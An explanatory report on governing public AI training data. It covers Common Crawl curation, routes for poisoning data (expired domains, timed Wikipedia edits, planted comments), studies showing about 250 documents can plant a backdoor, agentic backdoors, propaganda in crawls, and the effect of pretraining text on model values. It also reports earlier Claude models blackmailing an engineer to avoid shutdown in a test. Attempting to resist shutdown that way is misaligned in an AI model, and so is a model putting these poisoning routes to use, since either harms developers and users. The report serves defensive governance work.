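# Governing Shared Public Training Data: Protecting Models from Poisoning, Distorted Values and Misuse

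## What shared training data is and what can go wrong with it

A shared training dataset is a collection of text, images or other records that an organisation pools from many sources and offers to many developers for training AI models. *Common Corpus* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of about two trillion tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process), all of it out of copyright or under permissive licences, and names Anthropic among its users. But most training data for language models comes from the open web, and the largest free source is the archive of Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008. Its October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its data.

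A dataset's steward is the body that maintains it and decides what enters it and who may use it. Governance here means the rules and checks that stewards, and everyone else who handles the data, use to try to keep the resulting models sound and the data out of harmful use. This is hard mainly because almost anyone can write a web page and anyone can download the archive.

### From a web page to a model

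Suppose a cycling club's website has a page on how to straighten a bent wheel, with readers' comments underneath. Common Crawl's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, will skip the page if the site asks crawlers to stay away. Otherwise, the page's chance of being fetched depends on links to the club's domain. Common Crawl ranks each domain by how many others link to it, directly or indirectly, and fetches more pages from the high-ranking ones, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). If the crawler fetches the club's page, it stores the raw page, including the comments.

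Many leading developers do not disclose what they do with such pages next. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole route for the institute's open language model. They started from 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents and ran them through a curation pipeline, the series of extraction, filtering and deduplication steps that turns raw data into a training set. For the club's page it would go roughly like this:

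1. A program strips out the page's code and layout and keeps the running text.
2. Simple rules throw out pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and pages not in English. This cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents.
3. Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents, which left 9.7 billion. Among near-copies the pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one, so if someone edits the club's page lightly between two crawls, the later version tends to survive.
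4. Classifiers sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and score each for quality, which in practice means resemblance to a set of chatbot conversations and explanatory answers. The best-scoring pages can enter the training set up to seven times, and the worst do not enter at all.

The final mix held about six trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific papers and code. It drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number. If the club's page is among them, none of these steps tested whether its advice is correct or who wrote the comments. The institute then published both the mix and the larger pool behind it, so other developers can train on the same page without visiting the club's site.

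Training starts with pretraining, by far the longest stage, in which a program shows the model the mix and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting each next token. The Olmo team followed this with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selective material (over a fifth of it still web pages) and a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developers make it usable by training it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

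Pretraining and the stages directly after it took about 47 of the 56 days the team spent on its largest model. A developer who discovers bad pretraining data late may therefore have to repeat these stages.

### Who answers for the chain

At least five kinds of party now have a stake in the club's page. Contributors wrote it and commented on it. Hosts store and serve it, first the club's web provider and later Amazon, which hosts Common Crawl's archive for free. Stewards assemble datasets, and developers train on them. The fifth is anyone the page describes, such as the member whose phone number appears at the bottom.

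Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, identify almost the same groups, with data creators, hosts, aggregators and users. They point out that creators and hosts may not know their material is in a dataset. They leave out the people the data describes, which is reasonable in an account of who controls the data, since those people usually have no control over it.

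Control over what gets into the data is also split. The site owner decides whether strangers can post, the crawl operator decides what to capture, and the developer decides what to filter. Common Crawl states in its *Frequently asked questions* that it applies as few restrictions as possible to its data, and its director told Baack that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". A decent reason for this approach is that a researcher who measures hate speech on the web needs the hate speech left in.

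Developers have often not vetted the data before using it either. Baack found that many of them reuse a few filtered versions of Common Crawl, such as Google's C4 and EleutherAI's Pile-CC, whose makers built them to train a model and did not revise the filters afterwards. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out to do better, still included some Common Crawl data because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models. The Olmo 3 pipeline is much more elaborate than those older filters, but it also starts from an unvetted archive.

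*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) uses the term "dislocated accountability" for this pattern, in which each organisation treats others further up or down the chain as responsible. Governments have not clearly filled the gap. Sackley observes in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that in the UK one department leads on AI safety, a separate agency on cybersecurity and a research funder on data infrastructure, but none of them is responsible for dealing with tampered data. Publishing a dataset openly does not create a body to police it either. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of LAION-5B, a huge public list of image links that began without monitoring or graduated sanctions. Its makers withdrew it in 2023 after researchers found links to child abuse images.

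### Three dangers

**Poisoning** means deliberately placing material in training data to change how a model trained on it behaves. For example, an attacker might use a program to post comments on thousands of sites, including the cycling club's. Each comment would be a short question and answer that praises one carmaker over a rival. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data containing small amounts of such text, and the models shifted towards the favoured brand. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Sackley cites a joint study in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters.

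**Value-distorting content** is training material that shifts what a model favours, or how it behaves, away from its developer's intent, whether or not anyone meant it to. For example, the makers of Pile-CC trained their quality filter on pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times, which they used as examples of good writing. Baack notes that some of those upvotes probably came from Reddit's more toxic communities, and the filter then selected similar pages from across the web. Value-distorting content needs a separate name from poisoning because a steward who screens only for attackers would miss cases like this, where there was no attack. The two categories can still overlap, since a campaign of slanted comments would count as both.

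**Misuse** is using a dataset, or a model trained on it, for a purpose that nobody approved or that causes harm. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) gives the example of openly shared photographs that developers used to train facial recognition. The pictures were genuine and the dataset was accurate, so the harm came from how others used it.

Poisoning and value-distorting content damage the model itself, by compromising its integrity or moving it away from its intended values. *Model integrity* means that nobody has changed the model's behaviour without its developer's knowledge. *Intended values* are the preferences and standards of conduct that the developer meant to give it.

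Using the developer's intentions as the standard is a choice, and it is awkward for shared data because developers want different things from the same dataset. A team building a hate-speech detector, for example, needs pages that a chatbot company wants removed. A steward therefore cannot sensibly hold a dataset to one set of values. A more realistic aim is for each developer to know enough about the data that the model's values follow from that developer's own decisions.

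C4's filter dropped every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, which also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. Developers who train on C4 inherit that choice, most of them probably without having considered it. A developer can also have bad intentions. If a model does exactly what a fraudster built it to do, its integrity is intact and the problem is misuse.

### What biobanks do, and whom they guard against

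A biobank is a store of biological samples, such as blood, and health information about the donors, kept for research. The best known is UK Biobank, which has about half a million volunteers. Biobanks are useful to study because they have spent about two decades sharing data that many researchers need and a few people could abuse. Their failures in that time include a breach at UK Biobank.

Access to data of this kind ranges from open to controlled. With *open* access, anyone may download the data, as with Common Crawl. Health data can also be open once the steward has removed names and other identifiers, but *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) cites recent bans on studies that use NHANES, a public US health survey, as a sign that open data can still invite misuse. With *registered* access, users must identify themselves and accept rules, but nobody reviews each project.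 With *controlled* access, the steward releases data only to named users after approving their identity and purpose, usually through a data access committee. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) notes that many sensitive neuroscience and health datasets require credentials, applications and data-use agreements.

Access labels don't fully describe how programmes control access in practice. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) compares two programmes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At dbGaP, an archive of genetic data, a committee of federal employees reviews every request, even a second one from the same investigator. The All of Us programme has a Registered Tier and a Controlled Tier, which holds whole genomes and other sensitive records. However, it relies mostly on the user's credentials. The user's institution signs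 a contract, and the user passes an exam, accepts a code of conduct and posts a public description of each study.

All of Us also keeps individual records on its own platform, called a trusted research environment or enclave, where researchers analyse them without taking them away. A steward can therefore decide separately who gets access and where they work, and can be strict about one but not the other. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes how protection and long-term cost both rise from open data to enclaves, and how committees may exclude people who don't have the backing of a trusted institution.

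Many stewards of confidential data organise these decisions with the Five Safes, a framework of five questions that the UK Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s for research on confidential records. The right-hand column below applies each question to the poisoned comment on the cycling club's page.

| Element | What the steward asks | Effect on a poisoned comment |
|---|---|---|
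| Safe people | Will these users follow the rules? | None. The commenter never applies to use the data. |
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | None. The developer's purpose is legitimate. |
| Safe data | Could a user identify someone from the records? | Almost none. Removing names leaves the planted text in place. |
| Safe settings | Does the platform prevent unauthorised access and copying? | Some protection against later tampering, but the comment is already inside. |
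| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal anything confidential? | Almost none. A model with a backdoor can pass a privacy check. |

The framework does badly here because its designers built it to protect *confidentiality* from people who read data, whereas poisoning is an attack on *integrity* by people who write data. The National Academies make the related observation that NIH's genomic data policies deal mainly with the privacy of the people in the data and hardly address other dangers. This emphasis was reasonable for biobanks because few outsiders can write data to them. Their own staff and partner laboratories take the samples and record the measurements.

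A web dataset has no such protection, and restricting access to the finished dataset does not provide it. Graf and colleagues model an attacker who has no access to the training data, the code or the finished model, and who needs only the abilities of an ordinary website visitor and some publicly available filtering tools. Restricting access could also make poisoning harder to catch, since outside researchers were able to find harmful material in filtered web data because its makers had published it.

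Control over writing covers who can add or change an item, what checks the item must pass before it is added, and what record is kept of later changes. Control over reading covers who can obtain the data, for what purpose and in what setting. The facial-recognition case was a failure of control over reading, and checking the photographs for tampering would not have prevented it. Biobank experience should apply most directly to control over reading. A steward has to apply it more selectively to poisoning and value-distorting content.

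## How poisoned documents get into public datasets and how few are needed

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training data, and studied the effect on the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get anything into the data. It describes two ways, both of which depend on timing. One uses web addresses that have changed owners since a dataset's makers listed them. The other uses edits to Wikipedia that may last only a few minutes.

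### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many image datasets are only lists of links. LAION-400M holds about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each, and developers download the pictures from the original sites. Publishing links spares a dataset's makers the cost of storing the images and some of the copyright and privacy problems. However, the sites can change after the list is published. If a site's owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put a new picture at the old address. Developers who download the images after that get the new picture with the old caption.

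Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and found that every dataset included some that were for sale. An attacker could have spent $60 a year, at 2023 prices, to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar list almost twice as long. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But some of COYO-700M's domains had already lapsed on the day of its release, because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it.

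The team then bought a few domains from each list and returned an error to anyone who requested an image. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the targeted image 60% of the time.

Malicious edits to Wikipedia can end up in training data even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, and an edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. The program followed a published schedule and took the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Researchers cautiously estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English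 articles. They ran the same calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

These weaknesses have been only partly fixed. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and by the 2024 version of the paper six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, came with hashes, which are fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The most popular download tool could check them if the user turned that option on. COYO-700M had only a weaker fingerprint that an attacker can fool, and three large lists published after the first version of the paper had none. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini's team suggested shuffling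 or delaying the snapshots, but the paper reports no change.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them. The closest match they found was a domain speculator whose site returned an advert for every image request.

### Comment sections

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection that the Olmo team assembled for its model. About 97% come from Common Crawl, where an attacker cannot know which pages will end up in a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment like the carmaker one on the cycling club's page would get through anyway. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the step before it:

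P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page not filtered out)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text-extraction program that the Olmo team uses. The planted text came through 71.9% of the time. Then they applied the Olmo filters. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language check kept 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, which multiplies out to 5.5%. So the estimate is:

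0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About one attempt in 750 succeeds. If an attacker needs 250 documents to survive, as in the joint study that Sackley cites, they would have to target about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

The 190,000 figure counts pages picked at random from the crawl, not comments, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. Someone who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, provided the crawler visited every one of those pages. Graf and colleagues consider even the larger number within reach of automated commenting, so it should not reassure a steward much.

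In other respects, the estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Only about 23% of the comment pages the team counted had forms open to people without an account, and the team could not tell from a saved page whether the site blocks bots. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted only to their own test copies of WordPress, and they tried only one developer's filters. The figure of 250 also comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, more than thirty times the length of these comments, so 250 comments may not have the same effect.

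The team had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters each time, but this did not significantly increase the comments' survival rate. The likely reason is that the filters score a whole page, so whether a comment survives depends on the article above it. This limits what an attacker can gain by refining a comment, but it also means that almost any comment on a good page will pass, including one that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia.

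Another route, advertising, failed completely, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites without each owner approving the advert. Ad networks fill the space only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advert. Graf and colleagues also tried a crawler that runs the code, but most adverts then loaded inside sealed frames that keep their contents out of the page's own text. The little text that did appear came from the ad networks or was stray code. Nobody designed these barriers to protect training data, so a change in how ad networks deliver adverts could remove them.

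### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a dataset has to plant 260 million tokens in a set of 260 billion, and more if the next model's dataset is larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study behind the figure of 250 documents, tested whether the amount of poisoned data needed grows with the dataset.

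Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random text, to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when the phrase appears in a prompt. The researchers trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

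The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

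Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

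An attacker might need only 250 poisoned documents, so a percentage limit on malicious data offers little assurance. Even if a steward could guarantee that no more than 0.001% of a six-trillion-token dataset, the size of the Olmo 3 mix, was malicious, that would allow 60 million malicious tokens, or about 36,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Spot checks do little better. If 250 poisoned documents were among the 3.15 billion web documents behind that mix, a reviewer who read a million at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing even one. Wikipedia's tiny share of the data is not reassuring either, since poisoning 250 of its several million articles might be enough.

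A more useful measure is how many documents an attacker must plant for enough of them to get past the filter. If 250 must get through, a filter that catches 99% of the poison raises the number the attacker must plant to 25,000, whatever the size of the dataset. But a larger dataset makes planting them easier, because it draws on more places where strangers can write.

But 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues chose their two behaviours because both are easy to measure straight after pretraining. They did not test more complicated behaviours or datasets anywhere near six trillion tokens. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoor weakened as they continued training on clean text.

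In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in the larger models. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal it.

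With 250 documents, however, the attack failed in every run. With 2,500, a single 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of the triggered prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. Larger counts did not reliably predict success either. With 50,000 documents and one type of trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the spread. Still, they don't support the idea that a constant number of documents is enough for this kind of behaviour, and a steward should treat 250 as the figure for simple backdoors in models that have not yet had post-training.

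### How much survives instruction tuning

The carmaker comments work without a trigger, by shifting a model's preferences in general. To measure the shift, Graf and colleagues trained five models on Dolma 3 web text mixed with text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. Unpoisoned models did so a little over half the time. The researchers then instruction-tuned the models on clean example conversations and repeated the test.

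The table gives the shift towards the attacker's choice, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison: before → after tuning | 0.1% poison: before → after tuning | Share of the 0.1% shift that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
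| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data made models that had been close to neutral favour the attacker's company nearly three times in four. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% still produced more than half the shift seen at 0.1%.

Here too, larger models trained on more text, so 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The larger amount equals roughly 10,000 of the planted comments. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post about a quarter of a million comments to get that many into the data. Shifting a preference may therefore take far more work than planting a simple backdoor, although the team did not look for the minimum amount needed.

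After tuning, little of the shift remains in the two largest models. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels to make the poison less conspicuous, the shift at those sizes almost disappeared. With only 20 test items for each pair of companies, a gap of a point or two could be chance. These results are mildly encouraging for developers who post-train their models carefully, but tuning doesn't protect anyone who uses a base model directly.

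It also seems to conflict with the finding by Hu and colleagues that larger models retained their backdoor better. One possible reason is that example conversations train a model to answer ordinary questions, which may remove a general preference. But they never include the attacker's trigger, so they don't train the model to stop responding to it. This is a guess, and the two teams used different models, poison and tuning data.

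### Campaigns outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models. Real campaigns are harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on.

The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in enormous quantities. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. They found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes it easy to copy in bulk.

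Developers discard most of what they download, so a page in Common Crawl may not have reached any model. DFRLab tried to check whether propaganda had reached Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving the model the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model's training data stops in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers had to use older propaganda. The model completed an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

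Other campaigns were less successful. A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with a script, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text, much as it misses adverts. But the network's press releases were ordinary pages, and the model could reproduce one of them nearly word for word.

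DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data goes further than the evidence. The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda got past Meta's filters, but RT also writes for human readers, and nothing in the test indicates that RT meant to influence a model. A model that can recite an article will not necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about Ukraine, and DFRLab did not test whether it does. The growth of Pravda pages is a stronger reason for concern, because the researchers believe the network almost certainly exists to influence AI models. Its effect on models trained since 2024 is still unknown.

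News reports often confuse training with retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on the network's infiltration of "retrieved data". Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by hot-dog eating, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Pretraining takes weeks, so they almost certainly found the page by searching.

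A company can immediately block a site from its chatbot's searches, but if training on the site's text has changed the model, the company may have to retrain it.

Propaganda can also enter training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. An editor who relies on such a site may repeat its claims, even without copying its text, in an encyclopedia that many developers train on.

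Datasets in smaller languages are probably the most exposed to poisoning. Carlini and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia editions in these languages were often easier to poison, and the datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues add that a campaign can more easily make up a large share of a language's text when there is less of it overall.

### People who poison data in protest

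Some poisoning comes from people who oppose AI companies or object to developers using their work. In early 2026, The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* described Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers. Its organisers are anonymous, and the one who spoke to the outlet works for a large US technology company.

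Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a response to one trigger phrase in their models, which wrote normally without the trigger. Their work inspired the campaign, which reportedly misread it as showing that a few documents are enough to degrade a model's quality.

Making a model worse in general seems to depend on the poisoned share of the data after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

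Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity. C and a are fitted values that varied with model size and training length. If the pattern holds for web-scale training, a campaign like Poison Fountain would have to grow with the datasets to have the same effect. A steward can therefore worry less about such broad sabotage than about a few documents with a precise purpose.

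Nightshade, a similar tool for artists, alters a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but AI systems learn the wrong things from it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that such efforts may hit the wrong targets, because large AI companies filter their data heavily, whereas specialised systems in hospitals or banks often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. DFRLab likewise expects smaller developers to suffer most from propaganda, because they depend more on public data and filter it less. Protest poisoning could therefore do the most damage to people who rely on shared datasets and have little effect on the companies it is aimed at.

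*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more targeted version for programmers who publish code but do not want models trained on it. The method inserts short fragments of code that run without changing what the program does. It was tested on 100,000 Java functions and on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Altering 10% of the functions was enough to suppress the benefit of fine-tuning on the collection, and all the altered code still compiled and worked. An earlier method had to alter the entire dataset and usually broke the code. The owner can keep a clean copy for developers who have permission.

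This is a laboratory result about fine-tuning on a single protected collection. One owner's altered code would be a tiny share of a pool of billions of files and would probably do little. If many owners adopted the method, a steward would have trouble finding the altered files, since they work normally and the poisoning survived the cleaning tools that Xiao and colleagues tried. The damage would then reach every developer who uses the pool, including those who never took code without permission. Leaving out the work of owners who refuse permission gives them less reason to poison it.

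## Content that changes a model's values without an attacker's trigger

Value-distorting content is harder to define than poisoning because nobody needs to have planted it. A novel about a murderous computer and a state broadcaster's news report may both be exactly what they appear to be, and each alone has almost no effect on a model. Any distortion comes from the share of one kind of text in the training data, so a reviewer who judges documents one at a time will miss it.

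Measuring a shift in values also requires a baseline, and no training set is neutral. Researchers therefore compare several models whose training data differs in only one kind of content. The most direct experiment of this sort varies the training text about AI itself.

### Stories about AI

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, in sources ranging from films to safety research. If a prompt describes a base model as an AI, the model may therefore continue the text by behaving the way AIs usually do in its training data. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer wants, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

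Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. Language models wrote these documents for the experiment. One version's documents described AIs that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well.

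To score the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios based on writing about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The model picks one of two actions in each scenario, and its misalignment score is the share of bad choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Nearly two thirds of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents, roughly 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The rest had none, so the team could test whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

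The team then gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training data | Matched scenarios, before post-training | Unmatched scenarios, before post-training | Matched scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
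| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples cut the score from 45% to 9%, a much larger drop than removing the discussion of AI produced. The improvement was almost as large on unmatched scenarios. Post-training narrowed the gap between this model and the ordinary one from 36 points to 22, so more than half of the effect remained. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on ordinary capability tests by two to four points, depending on the timing.

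The bad examples had a smaller effect, raising the score by six points on matched scenarios and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same kind of documents only during midtraining, the score rose to 67%, and it was still 45% after post-training, ten points above the ordinary model. A steward should probably worry more about a small dataset that developers use late in training than about similar text in a general web crawl.

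These figures warrant caution for several reasons. Random guessing would score 50% on a test with two options, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests weak preferences more than bad ones. The synthetic documents also closely resembled the test, and the improvement was much smaller when the team instead used classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI. The team trained each version only once and without reinforcement learning, which most leading developers rely on. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had none of their added documents, and it scored 15% after its own post-training. Better conventional training may therefore do about as much good as adding such documents.

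Even the midtraining version used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly 1,200 times the text in the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor. The scores settled early in midtraining, so less text might have been enough, but a few planted stories are unlikely to have this effect.

### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In conversation, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally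 well, and neither did worse than the third. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The effect seems to fade as the test becomes less like the documents.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. Some of its earlier Claude models had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Teaching Claude Why* that in situations its safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This makes the science fiction explanation plausible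 but doesn't prove it, because such training might reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

The same researchers got a larger improvement from much less text. Training on about 3 million tokens of example conversations, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, cut misbehaviour on three related tests from 22% to about 1%.

Fine-tuning can undo good values with just as little data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In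 conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

These results mostly support the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining text does. The group has an interest in the question, since critics have told it to stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI. O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, considers the effect real but is not sure it is among the most important risks.

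Pretraining may still affect how a model responds to harmful fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as risky advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples gave no protection against this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that in a synthetic test, greater exposure to misaligned responses in pretraining roughly doubled the spread of misbehaviour to other subjects, from 7% to 15%, but only on the hardest task. The pretraining mix made little difference on the easiest task.

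### State media in the training data

Governments publish news in bulk, usually free and in many languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages, and found 118 million articles from state media. They classified state outlets with editorial freedom, such as the BBC, as independent and the rest as controlled. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

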